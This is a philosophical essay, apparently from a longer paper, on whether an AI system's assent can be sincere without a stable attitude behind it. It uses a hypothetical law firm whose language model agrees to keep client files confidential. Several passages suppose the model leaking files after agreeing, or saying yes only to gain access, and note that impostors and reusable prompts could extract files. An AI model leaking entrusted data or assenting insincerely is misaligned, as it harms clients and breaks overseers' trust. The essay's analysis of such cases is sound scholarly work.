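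These cases make the orthodox condition doubtful, but they don't show that sincerity is independent of the speaker's state of mind. Michael takes himself to like cherries, and Sheila regards the question of nuts as closed as far as Aaron is concerned. Speakers we are inclined to call sincere still take things to be as they say, at least for the purpose at hand.

### Sincere judgement and contrary habits

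A person can also know her own mind fairly well and still fail to act on what she says. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and argues for it with conviction. But on the first day of term, the black students in her class never look bright to her. She is more surprised by an insightful comment from one of them than from a white student, and the bias affects her marking. She may be well aware of all this and trying to change. The paper also describes Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism who repeatedly and sincerely judges that death is not bad, but trembles on the battlefield.

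Schwitzgebel counts both as in-between believers and describes both as sincere. He points out that the orthodox condition can't then be right, because it requires a belief that neither quite has. He mentions two possible replacements. Sincerity might require only an occurrent judgement, or a cluster of dispositions too small to amount to belief. He doesn't choose between them and recommends working with an intuitive notion of sincerity.

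Anyone who wants to keep the three-step argument has to describe Juliet differently. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that people believe what they judge true on reflection, so on their view Juliet fully believes in equality. Gendler calls her other reactions "aliefs", habitual responses that don't follow the evidence as beliefs do. This keeps the link between sincerity and belief, but it no longer requires belief to involve a robust pattern, since a belief can coexist with years of contrary reactions.

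Schwitzgebel also doubts that responsiveness to evidence separates judgements from habits so neatly. People who learn that "LOL" stands for "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love" soon react to it differently, so habits do respond to evidence. But he suspects that many liberals would be slow to change their judgements about racial equality if good evidence against it came in.

David Hunter suggests instead that people can have beliefs they judge to be false, much as a smoker can have a craving he rejects. Juliet would then believe that black people are less intelligent, and the orthodox condition would make her insincere whenever she argues for equality. But it is hard to call her insincere when she has weighed the evidence, is shocked by open racism and isn't trying to fool anyone.

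A few contrary reactions would not put Juliet's belief in doubt. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes a person on a skywalk who trembles and sweats, although what she says suggests she believes she is safe. Schwitzgebel similarly says that someone trembling on a glass floor still believes it will hold, because the deviation is narrow and arguably excused. Juliet's bias is broader, shaping her judgements about essays, job applicants and cashiers.

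Someone who still insists that Juliet doesn't really mean what she says may be questioning how deep her belief goes rather than whether she is sincere. Schwitzgebel says he values family over work, yet he leaves home early, returns late and thinks about philosophy on holiday, so his wife asks whether he really believes that family is more important. He thinks the best answer is "kind of". She is asking about the depth of his belief, though she could have accused him of lying if she had caught him saying it only to please her.

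Unnsteinsson challenges the idea that a speaker's conscious judgment settles whether they are sincere. He imagines someone who firmly believes that their friend Peg should have a golden bathtub for her birthday, but would be ashamed to admit it. This person says "A golden bathtub would be nice" and thinks of it as one suggestion among others. Unnsteinsson argues that the unadmitted belief can determine what the remark means, and that such states can also determine whether a speaker is sincere. If so, introspection is a poor test of sincerity. But his argument assumes the orthodox condition and works out what follows from it on two theories of meaning, so it can't be used to defend that condition against Michael or Juliet.

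On balance, Juliet's case is a good reason to reject the conclusion of the three-step argument. The case also applies to agreements. If Juliet promised her dean to mark every essay by the same standard, she could mean it and still mark unfairly that night.

### Minds still being made up

People who are partway through thinking about something also pose a problem for the premise that attitudes are robust patterns. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel calls the attitudes they hold at that stage transitional and the ones they end up with terminal. In one of her examples, a murderer frames Fred, and Detective Fletcher looks at the planted evidence and becomes 90% confident that Fred did it. Without gathering any new evidence, she then studies what she has more closely and notices details that don't fit. Her confidence falls to 2%, and she comes to believe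 that Fred is innocent.

Not every attitude is stable. Fletcher's 90% was a real attitude, but it had what Staffel calls a "throwaway" nature. It reflected how far she had got, and she dropped it as soon as she got further. She wasn't being careless. Staffel (2024), in *Suspension in Inquiry*, applies the theory's claim that an attitude's justification works differently depending on whether someone forms it along the way or as a conclusion.

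It doesn't follow that Fletcher could have sincerely told a reporter "Fred did it". Staffel argues that confidence and suspended judgement can be transitional but outright belief can't, because believing something means treating the question as settled. She also observes that people who are still deliberating avoid flat claims, and instead say that they can't tell yet, or that it looks like Fred but they need to think more. A defender of the stability demand can therefore restrict the premise to outright beliefs, which flat claims express.

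Exam answers seem to be an exception. Staffel's logic student Una is 80% sure that a formula is a tautology (true under every assignment of truth values) when she runs out of time and writes "tautology". She hasn't finished thinking, but nobody would accuse her of insincerity. In *Problems of Sincerity*, Moran (2005) discusses a student who answers a question about the causes of the American Civil War by repeating what the lectures said, though he doubts it. Moran says this student speaks insincerely without trying to deceive anyone. Eriksson replies that the question of sincerity doesn't arise, since the examiner only wants to know whether the student understood the lectures. Eriksson's reply seems better, and it explains why Una is not a counterexample.

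At 90%, Fletcher has not reached a conclusion. According to Staffel, terminal attitudes usually have some stability, but they are terminal because the reasoning has finished, and new evidence could overturn one within the hour. Hinchman similarly describes judging that something is so as closing the question and taking on a commitment, though the person may reopen the question. An attitude can therefore be settled without being stable for long, and a flat yes seems to require only that the attitude be settled.

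### Beliefs and opinions

Some philosophers separate the attitudes that guide conduct from those that guide speech. Schwitzgebel credits this distinction to Daniel Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978), which includes the essay *How to Change Your Mind*. Dennett uses "belief" for what informs our actions and reactions very broadly, and "opinion" for something primarily verbal. Schwitzgebel describes several philosophers, including Ronald de Sousa in *How to Give a Piece of Your Mind* (1971), as tempted by an even narrower view, that believing something is just being disposed to avow it. He isn't sure that any of them fully accepts it.

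Dennett's terms fit Juliet well. She has an egalitarian opinion, and her sincere assertions express it. An opinion involves dispositions, such as defending the claim and objecting when others deny it, but these affect less of her life than those of a belief would.

The distinction is harder to draw for the firm's model, because nearly everything it does is verbal. It leaks a file by writing a summary, just as it affirms confidentiality by writing "yes". The useful comparison is between what it writes about confidentiality and what it writes about other subjects. If a model had only an opinion that the files were confidential, it might explain the duty of confidence very well and then paste a client's bank details into a letter.

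The model might also accept the terms without believing anything new. Philosophers commonly distinguish acceptance from belief, and Staffel describes acceptance as voluntary and not bound by evidence. Her example is someone who thinks Newtonian physics is incorrect but relies on it for a particular piece of reasoning. The model could similarly treat every labelled file as confidential while working on the firm's letters, even if it doubted some of the labels. That would be enough for it to agree to the terms sincerely, but not to claim sincerely that the files are confidential.

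### Rameau's nephew

Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), writes that "sincerity at the most basic level is simply openness, a lack of inhibition". On his view, people naturally say what they think, whereas an insincere speaker has to adjust what they say. Eriksson objects that openness doesn't guarantee belief, since a man who is deceiving himself may spontaneously say that his girlfriend isn't having an affair without believing it.

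In the book's eighth chapter, Williams considers a person who has openness and little else. His example is the title character of Denis Diderot's dialogue *Rameau's Nephew*. IAI's *Authenticity and Modernity*, an essay on the ideal of being true to oneself, describes the nephew as able to play roles at will but unable to stick to any of them. On Williams's reading, the nephew means each thing as he says it but has no settled views, so he isn't hiding any. He would answer honestly if someone asked for his opinion, but it would be unwise to rely on him to keep it.

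Williams thinks that much of what passes through people's minds is not yet clearly a belief, a wish or a passing mood. Other people ask what we think, rely on the answer and expect it to be much the same next week. He thinks that taking part in these exchanges helps to steady the mind, so that some of what we say becomes what we believe.

If he is right, the stability demand gets the order partly wrong, because a stable attitude can result from sincere speech. Schwitzgebel's description of avowal as "commissive", meaning that it commits the speaker to something, is compatible with this. Someone who sincerely says that their students deserve respect still has to bring their habits into line, and until they do, others may fairly say that they don't deeply believe it. Becoming steadier doesn't always improve a belief, since someone may stand by a hasty remark only because colleagues heard it.

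Harry Frankfurt ends *On Bullshit* (2005) by discussing people who have lost confidence that they can find out how things really are, and who try to be true to themselves instead. He sees no reason to think that people's own natures are more definite or easier to know than anything else. He thinks they are less stable than the natures of other things, and concludes that, to the extent that this is so, sincerity is bullshit.

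This objection is strong against sincerity as faithfulness to one's whole self, but weaker against the sincerity of a particular yes. Whether Jane means it when she agrees to feed the dog at five depends only on whether there is a fact about what she is willing to do at five, not on whether she has a definite nature. In-between cases suggest that sometimes there may be no such fact. But Frankfurt's general doubt doesn't show that there never is, and Williams's account explains how such a fact could come to exist.

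### Meaning it now and keeping it later

In Eriksson's example, a speaker's record seems to count against his sincerity. David, a sex addict, has repeatedly promised his wife that he will stop sleeping with other women, and has broken every promise almost at once. He promises again, and thinks he intends to stop. Eriksson suggests that in one sense David is not sincere, because he has no good grounds for thinking he can keep his word. If he had just come back from successful treatment, the same promise would be more acceptable.

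Treatment would give David's wife better reason to rely on him. But it seems clearer to say that the untreated David may be sincere but is unreliable, and that he wrongs her by inviting her to count on him. If we use one word for both insincerity and unreliability, it becomes harder to ask whether he intended to stop. His record is evidence about that, since someone who heads for another affair minutes after promising to stop may never have intended to. But it is only evidence, because with a different history he could have had the same intention and a better chance of carrying it out.

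Reliability can also occur without sincerity. If the firm's software blocks the text of any labelled file from leaving the system, the firm can rely on the files staying private even if the model agreed insincerely.

Moran warns against treating sincerity as a guarantee that words match beliefs, since sincere speakers can be wrong about what they believe. He also thinks telling does more than give hearers information about the speaker's mind, which they could get at least as well by reading it directly. The speaker, and not just the fact that the speaker has a belief, is supposed to give the hearer a reason to believe. Agreements seem to work similarly. The firm might predict from the model's internal activity that it will protect the files, but that would not give the firm the model's agreement.

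### What a momentary yes still requires

If sincerity at a moment doesn't require a lasting attitude, it must still require something, or any program that printed "yes" would be sincere. When the assent is to a claim, the obvious candidate is occurrent judgement. But in people this is usually a conscious episode, and there is no agreement on whether language models have conscious episodes. Schwitzgebel's other option, a cluster of dispositions smaller than belief, is easier to apply because one can describe it while leaving consciousness aside, as he does with belief*.

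For an agreement, the cluster would have to centre on an intention. When the model says yes to the firm, it would have to connect "confidential" with the labelled files and with what disclosing them would involve. It would need to have already decided whether to accept the terms, rather than saying yes while it worked out an answer. It would also have to be disposed, at that moment, to do the more obvious things that follow from the agreement, such as declining if it was next asked for one of the files. And it could not at the same time be planning to disclose them, or be saying yes merely to get the firm to open the folder.

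Suppose the model meets these requirements when it agrees. An hour later, after a long exchange about train times, a clerk asks for a file and the model provides it. The firm has good reason to complain, and perhaps to stop using the model. But the leak doesn't show that the model agreed insincerely, because it may have lost the intention by then, or kept it and failed to act on it.

Suppose that immediately after saying yes, the model would have given the same file to anyone who asked for "what we know about this client". If it would have done so because it failed to connect the request with the agreement, it would be a little like Juliet, who means what she says although much of what she does goes against it. If it would have failed with nearly every request, including the plain ones, its yes would express hardly anything. There is no sharp line between these cases, but neither depends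 on what the model does an hour later.

The firm could investigate this by saving the conversation just after the yes and continuing it from there many times, with a different request each time. Nobody can do that with a person, who would remember the earlier questions. The replies would show how broad the model's dispositions were at that point, but not what produced them. They also wouldn't show whether an intention present at nine o'clock will still be there at ten, which is the firm's practical worry.

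## How stable must an attitude be for an agreement?

A yes may be sincere without a lasting attitude behind it, but the case for requiring stability is stronger when someone agrees to terms than when someone agrees with a claim. Someone who says "Yes, the shop is shut" has told the hearer what they need to know, and it hardly matters if the speaker has forgotten about the shop by evening. But if Jane agrees with Mike at lunchtime to feed the dog at five, her words are not enough, because Mike wants the dog fed. Agreeing to terms expresses an intention about later conduct, and that conduct is usually what the other party wants.

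### Why intentions resist reconsideration

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future when they could decide everything as it comes up. One reason is that people often lack time to deliberate when they have to act. Another is that they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. In his example, Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to reach the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then. His spouse can plan to meet him when he arrives.

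None of this would work if he kept reconsidering whether to fly. Bratman therefore treats resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention. Someone who has decided to do something is normally disposed not to reconsider it unless a relevant belief or desire changes.

Bratman thinks intentions also resist some new information. Suppose he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. If he stopped to reconsider, he might reasonably switch to the concert. But reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans, so it may also be reasonable to buy the ticket without reconsidering. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what one now knows. Bratman thinks this comparison hides the pressure to stick to a plan.

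New information sometimes removes that choice. If the theatre has burned down, he has to reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they can't. In cases like the more expensive ticket, people mostly rely on habit, since they can't deliberate about every possible change of plan. Bratman judges such habits by how well they serve a person's aims in the long run, which depends partly on whether others can plan with that person. If you rarely drop a lunch date when something slightly better turns up, I will be more willing to make one with you.

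If Bratman is right, a speaker who intends something when saying yes is already disposed to keep intending it. On his account, a model that would abandon its plan at the first mention of train times never intended to withhold the files, though it might have had a passing preference for doing so. But a speaker can lose this disposition, as the wine glass lost its fragility when it melted, so the account requires only that an intention tend to last.

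Plans can also lapse without anyone reconsidering them. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's notion of stability needs supplementing for such cases, and proposes a further norm, plasticity. The model that hands over a file after an hour's chat about trains may well be an example. Perhaps it never reconsidered its agreement and simply failed to act on it.

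If Bratman learns on his way to the theatre that a string quartet is playing nearby, he can go to the concert instead. But if he has agreed to meet a friend at the theatre, he needs the friend to release him first.

### Stability without stubbornness

Bratman faces a version of J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule utilitarians, who judge rules by their consequences and acts by the rules. Smart argued that if the only case for a rule is that following it does good, then following it where it plainly does harm is "rule-worship". Similarly, if a habit of not reconsidering is justified by its long-run benefits, it seems silly to persist when changing one's mind would obviously be better. Bratman agrees that one shouldn't persist in such cases, writing that "reasonable stability is not stubbornness". He holds that one must reconsider when doing so is obviously worth the trouble, unless one has a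 special reason to distrust one's own judgement.

The exception matters for the law firm. People who want files they shouldn't have will claim to be the senior partner, and their messages might make disclosure look obviously right. This gives the model a special reason to distrust its judgement when it gets such a message. It could decline, or check with someone at the firm, without being stubborn.

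Richard Holton writes about people who expect their judgement to shift. He calls an intention a resolution if someone forms it to withstand contrary inclinations. A review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him defining weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the very inclinations it was meant to defeat. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) explains that Holton counts a change of intention as weakness only if the person should not have made it. By this standard, a runner who resolves to train all winter is weak if she stops because of the cold, since the cold was why she needed a resolution, but not if she stops because she has broken her ankle.

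Holton holds that a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to be deflected from it. Liberman (*Reconsidering Resolutions*, 2016) objects that the second intention is as open to temptation as the first. The same doubt applies to telling a model, "Keep the files secret, and don't let anyone talk you out of it." The second instruction adds more text to the context, and only testing can show whether it helps.

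It is also hard to intend to do something if you expect to have no reason to do it when the time comes. Bratman discusses Gregory Kavka's puzzle in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you sick but won't kill you. You will know in the morning whether you have the money, so you can see at midnight that drinking in the afternoon will gain you nothing. Edward McClennen holds that a "resolute" person would form the intention and drink, because people with that policy end up richer, but Bratman thinks it would be silly to drink.

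The firm's arrangement can look similar if the model wanted only access. The firm opens the folder because the model has said yes, and the model then has nothing more to gain by keeping its word. A model that gives weight to the firm's interests still has a reason to keep it, since the firm goes on relying on it. *Strength of Will* (Holton 2009), a lecture handout, distinguishes two principles that bear on such cases. The stronger forbids you to form an intention if you believe that, if you reconsidered it when the time came, you should revise it. The weaker forbids this only if you believe that you should then reconsider and revise it. The weaker principle suits agreements better, because people often agree to things they will later have some reason to get out of, and part of what they undertake is not to reopen the matter.

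Bratman ends by conjecturing that someone designing a planning machine can build in whichever policy works best over time, even if the machine then keeps to a plan that a reflective person would drop. He was writing in 1992 about planners with limited computing resources, not about language models, but the firm might want to apply his idea. It could adopt a rule that no message in the chat, however persuasive, can release a labelled file. This somewhat rigid rule would sometimes block the real senior partner, but the firm could accept that if a human colleague were available to release the file.

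### A test for stable belief

Hannes Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, offers a formal account of belief that is stable without being rigid. Very roughly, a believer must be confident of something and stay confident under every supposition that leaves it possible. The slides *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* give the definition. For a person whose degrees of belief are P, and a threshold r, a proposition X is stable if and only if

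P(X | Y) > r

for every Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above zero. P(X | Y) is the probability of X on the supposition that Y is true, which equals the probability of X and Y together divided by the probability of Y.

Take r = 0.5, and suppose there are three possibilities about the Harlow file:

- w₁: the client asked the firm to keep it confidential;
- w₂: the client didn't ask, but a court order makes it confidential;
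- w₃: neither is true, and the file is public.

Suppose there are three possibilities, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and let X be {w₁, w₂}, the proposition that the file is confidential. Two clerks, Ann and Bill, each give X a probability of 0.90, but they divide it differently between w₁ and w₂. Ann gives the three possibilities probabilities of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10, while Bill gives them 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10.

| What the clerk supposes | Ann's probability for X | Bill's probability for X |
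|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| There is no court order: {w₁, w₃} | 0.54 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.84 | 0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.89 |
| The client never asked: {w₂, w₃} | 0.36 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.78 | 0.05 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 0.33 |

Any supposition that rules out w₃ raises both probabilities to 1, so Ann's never falls below about 0.78 and her belief is stable. Bill's belief is unstable because, if he hears that the client never asked for secrecy, he should conclude that the file is probably public. The supposition that lowers X's probability most leaves only the least likely possibility inside X and everything outside it. With a threshold of 0.5, X is stable just when each possibility inside it is more probable than everything outside it combined. The least likely possibility inside X has probability 0.36 for Ann and 0.05 for Bill, so only Ann's exceeds the 0.10 outside it.

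Asking the clerks how sure they are would not tell them apart, and even very high confidence can be unstable. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the probability that ticket 7 loses is 0.999. If we suppose that the winner is either 7 or 8, that probability drops to 0.5, which is not above the threshold.

The definition allows Ann to give up X for relevant reasons, because it covers only suppositions compatible with X. If she learns that w₃ is true, her probability for X falls to zero, as it should. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) studies how beliefs that meet Leitgeb's condition change with new evidence.

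The condition may not capture belief. In *Beliefs, buses and lotteries* (2015), Staffel argues that rational belief can't be stably high confidence, though she acknowledges that the theory reconciles three attractive ideas: that beliefs should be consistent, that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and that believing something is being confident enough of it. One reason for doubt is that the weights don't show where the confidence came from. A clerk who had never seen the Harlow file could arrive at Ann's numbers from statistics about the firm's other files. It would then be more natural to say the clerk thinks the file is very probably confidential than to say she believes it is.

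The definition also doesn't involve the passage of time. Ann's belief is stable because of how her probabilities are arranged now. Leitgeb's condition is similar in this respect to the experiment of saving the conversation just after the model says yes and continuing it in many different ways, where each continuation serves as a supposition. To apply the condition to an agreement, we would have to replace the probability that the file is confidential with the probability that the model withholds it, and count only continuations in which the agreement is still in force. We would also have to include continuations with flattery and rewording, although neither is evidence about the file.

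### What doctors ask of a patient's choice

Doctors regularly have to decide whether to act on a patient's yes or no. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot who refuses an amputation. She says she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor of 15 years has noticed growing confusion and thinks she may be depressed. Appelbaum says the doctor should check whether she can communicate a choice, understand what he told her, appreciate what it means for her, and reason about the options. If she can do all four, her refusal stands, even if it seems unwise. Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso listed the same four abilities in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988).

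Stability is relevant to the first ability, making a choice. Appelbaum says that frequent reversals may indicate a lack of capacity if a psychiatric or neurological condition causes them. *Performing capacity evaluations*, a guide for clinicians, goes further and says that a patient who vacillates does not have capacity. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* requires only that a patient be able to express a choice, which she could do even if she changed her answer every hour.

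The demand for a steady choice is practical, because a surgeon can't operate on a patient who consents at nine and refuses at ten. If the patient consented out of confusion, operating would also wrong her. Appelbaum's wording seems better than the guide's, because a patient who changes her mind after hearing of a new risk is using the abilities being assessed. Neither wording tests sincerity, since a patient may be sincere both when she consents and when she later refuses.

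An assessment like this would help the firm decide whether to open the folder at all. The model should be able to explain what the agreement covers, recognize that it applies to the files it is given, and give the same answer when asked again. Unlike the doctor, who is protecting the person making the choice, the firm would be protecting its clients. It could still use what Appelbaum calls the "sliding scale", on which assessors set a stricter test when a bad decision would do more harm. A folder of bank details would need more testing than a folder of press releases.

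### What courts ask of a promise

Contract law depends much less on the speaker's state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia, 1954), W. O. Lucy and A. H. Zehmer had been drinking in a restaurant when Lucy bet that Zehmer wouldn't take $50,000 for his farm. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, and he and his wife signed it. He later said that he had been "high as a Georgia pine" and was only trying to make Lucy admit that he didn't have the money.

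The court thought the sale was serious, but held that Zehmer would be bound even if he had secretly been joking. The men had discussed the terms for forty minutes, and Zehmer had rewritten the document so that his wife could sign too. By the next day Lucy had arranged for his brother to put up half the money, and the day after that he hired a lawyer to examine the title. A reasonable person in Lucy's position would have taken Zehmer at his word. Quoting the first Restatement of Contracts, an authoritative summary of American contract law, the court said that forming a contract does not require mental assent. According to Cooley Law School, the second Restatement likewise requires a manifestation of assent.

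This rule protects people who rely on what others say and do, since they can't inspect one another's minds. It doesn't apply when the listener knows that the speaker means something else. If Lucy had known about the joke, he couldn't have held Zehmer to the apparent meaning of his words.

A language model isn't a legal person, so no court would enforce the confidentiality agreement against it. But if a new employee had typed the same yes, it would count as outward assent, whatever the employee privately intended. By that standard, whether there was an agreement doesn't depend on any attitude, stable or not.

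Courts ask about intention when someone claims that a promise was fraudulent. Ayres and Klass (2006), in *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, quote the rule in the second Restatement of Torts, which covers civil wrongs: a promise implies that the promisor intends to perform, so a promise made without that intention is fraudulent. The other party then has a remedy for relying on a false statement about the promisor's mind. In a companion paper, Ayres and Klass cite Lord Bowen, an English judge, who held that a person's state of mind is as much a matter of fact as the state of their digestion.

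Promissory fraud depends on what the promisor intended when she made the promise. *Promissory Fraud Without Breach* (Klass and Ayres, 2004) points out that breach alone doesn't prove fraud, because the promisor may have changed her mind later. *The promise is the lie*, a guide for litigators in the Daily Journal, therefore advises looking for facts from the time of the promise, such as a conflicting plan, an inability to perform or a pattern of similar broken promises. This is the legal standard closest to asking whether the model's yes was sincere, and the firm would need the same kind of evidence. A leak in reply to the next request would be stronger evidence of insincerity than a leak an hour later.

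Ayres and Klass also distinguish not intending to perform from intending not to perform. A model that typed yes with no plan either way would be in a different position from one already planning to disclose the files. They add that promisors can misstate their own intentions without realising it, a possibility courts tend to overlook. They argue that such promisors shouldn't be liable for fraud unless they were at least reckless.

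They would go further, because they think the other party cares about the promisor's intention mainly as a guide to whether the promisor will perform. They propose that, unless the circumstances suggest otherwise, courts should read a promise as also representing that performance is more likely than not. This could be a demanding standard for the firm's model. Suppose it refuses any one request for a labelled file 95% of the time, and its lapses are independent. The probability that it refuses all of twenty requests is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have an even chance of keeping the agreement over those twenty requests, it would have to refuse each one about 96.6% of the time.

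Under their proposal, what the firm already knew would also matter. A credit card company that charges a high-risk customer a high interest rate can hardly complain that the customer's promise to repay misled it. The firm would be in much the same position if it had measured the model's leaks before opening the folder.

### Do people meet the standard?

People often lack the stability that critics ask of models. In one study that Appelbaum cites, as many as 48% of 302 patients with acute medical conditions lacked the capacity to consent to treatment, and their clinicians had identified only about a quarter of those who did. People also give inconsistent answers to surveys. By Lucy's account, Zehmer had accepted $20,000 for the same farm seven or eight years earlier and then backed out. If a patient's consent were valid only when no rewording or pressure could change it, doctors could seldom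 rely on it.

Doctors and courts don't require perfect steadiness of people, which is a good objection to demanding it of a language model. Doctors presume that adults are competent, and Appelbaum would deny competence only to those at the very bottom of the range of performance. So it would be unfair to call a model's assent insincere because of lapses we would excuse in a colleague.

The objection has less force when the firm is deciding how far to rely on the model. Human agreements don't depend on intentions alone. Whatever Zehmer intended that Saturday, by the following week he didn't want to sell, and the court ordered him to sell anyway. People also have reputations to lose and colleagues who remind them what they said. The threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a model, and someone who finds a prompt that makes it disclose a file can reuse that prompt in a new conversation. Unless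 the firm's software blocks the disclosure, more depends on the model's dispositions, so they may need to be more stable than a person's to give clients the same protection.

Appelbaum reports that when five physicians rated patients' competence from videotaped assessments, they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Their score was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Giving physicians specific legal standards raised the score to 0.46. This disagreement is a further reason for the firm to settle in advance what counts as a lapse.

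## Whose attitude would a language model's assent express?

When a colleague agrees to something on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, we know who changed their mind, but this is less clear with a language model. Suppose two clerks at the law firm each open a conversation with the same model, give it the same folder and ask it, in the same words, to accept the confidentiality terms. In conversation A the assistant accepts. In conversation B it refuses, saying that it can't promise to withhold anything. Neither conversation includes anything from the other. The firm can conclude that the model's attitude to the terms is unstable only if the same party gave both answers.

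The attitude could belong to the trained model, which runs in both conversations, to the character (the person-like speaker the model produces, here a helpful assistant), or to something that exists only within a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call the choice among these candidates the individuation problem, and point out that it arises even for people who treat a model's beliefs as a useful fiction. A test of stability compares answers from the same party, so nobody can interpret the result without deciding which candidate that is.

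### The trained model

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate, although it seems the obvious one because it is what the developer trained and what the firm pays to use. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons. A model is an abstract object, like a mathematical function, and need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, although whatever we are talking to seems to change. It also behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

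The second reason affects what "unstable" could mean here. The weights are the same in A and B, so the model's disposition didn't change between them. If the contexts were identical too, so was its probability of saying yes. The model had a constant disposition to give conflicting answers. If the model is the party, its fault is that it never settled on an answer, rather than that it abandoned one.

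In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), language models drafted constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. In each session, a single model played all the characters, including an Idealist, a Pragmatist and, in half the sessions, an adversary called the Hegemon. The characters then voted on the clauses. When the Z-AI model played the Hegemon, it voted against about 94% of them. If these votes are the model's own, it both assented to and rejected many of the same clauses in a single session. It seems more natural to say that the characters disagreed.

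But giving a character a name and a role doesn't guarantee that it will have attitudes of its own. When the Mistral model played the Hegemon, it voted for every clause, and its opening proposals were as cooperative as everyone else's.

### The conversation

Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He also considers the hardware, but a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can serve many conversations at once. The record passed from each step to the next connects them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's definition, on which one running copy of a model is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history as its context. A thread is a series of such successors.

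So if the clerk's next message in A goes to a different data centre, the clerk is still talking to the party that agreed, because the record of the agreement is sent with the message. Conversation B never received that record and is a separate thread. Chalmers compares this with the television series *Severance*, in which some people have one personality at work and another at home. If someone's work self agreed to keep a secret, their home self would not know about it. By this standard, A and B are no more inconsistent than two new employees who respond differently to the same contract.

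Chalmers thinks a thread can survive a change of model, as when a provider switches from a fast model to one that reasons for longer. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because a model's plans are partly in its internal activity. They cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model began the line, and then steered its wording towards that ending. If a second model took over halfway through the line, it would have the words so far but would need its own plan, and might end with "habit". Similarly, a model that took over just after another had written "I agree" would have those words, but not necessarily any intention behind them.

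### The character

Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, describes simple chat assistants as playing roles. The same model can produce a helpful assistant or a villain, and it is neither. Shanahan says it doesn't play one well-defined character even within a conversation. Because the program samples its words, he thinks of the model as playing a set of characters at once, all consistent with the conversation so far. In Tufino's game of Twenty Questions, a lamp and a car were both possible until the model answered.

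The assistant's yes rules out characters who would have refused the firm's terms, but a discreet assistant and a careless one who hands over files at the first polite request would both say yes. If the model could still continue as either, nothing has yet settled whether the agreement was sincere. This matters less if nearly every continuation protects the files, since the careless assistant is then very unlikely.

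Shanahan's remarks about tools weaken the comparison between a model's promises in a role and an actor's proposal on stage, which doesn't leave the actor engaged. When an assistant can send emails and make purchases, he sees little difference between playing the part and really doing it, because the emails and purchases are real. He says that such an assistant fulfils its intentions, though he denies that it has needs or desires of its own. The firm's files would likewise really be disclosed, whoever was playing the clerk's assistant.

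Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, go further and argue that characters plausibly have minds. They rely on Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern, which lets us describe something more efficiently than by listing all its physical details. Someone who treats the assistant as intending to keep its agreement can make a reasonable guess about whether it will release the Harlow file, which nobody could feasibly predict from the electrical activity of the chips.

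Keeling and Street test the argument on a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen. Her friend can predict the queen's next move from what the queen wants. But Keeling and Street don't credit the queen with a mind, because Roberta's own beliefs and wishes predict the move just as well, and also explain what happens when she steps out of the role. The same reasoning would count against crediting the assistant with a mind if the model behind it had a mind like Roberta's. They think it doesn't, because it lacks a coherent psychology apart from its characters. If researchers found a model pursuing the same aims through all its characters, there would be less reason to credit the assistant with a mind of its own.

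Keeling and Street locate the character in the conversation. They accept that the model's weights may already contain the makings of a helpful assistant, but call this a merely potential mind until a conversation brings it out. That suggests that different assistants speak in A and B. Beckmann and Butlin describe another possibility, that a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces a particular stable character. The same helpful assistant would then be present in both conversations, and it could believe a claim in one and deny it in the other if users had told it different things. They compare this to a person believing different things at different times because of different experiences. This defence is weaker for A and B, where the clerks told the assistant the same things.

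In the series *Pantheon*, captors run several digital copies of an engineer named Chanda and wipe their memories each day. The copies share his skills, temperament and values, so it is natural to call each one Chanda. But if one copy promised to keep a secret, the others wouldn't have promised anything, though they probably would if asked. Their shared character is therefore good evidence of what each copy would assent to, but poor evidence that it has already done so.

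### Birch's objection

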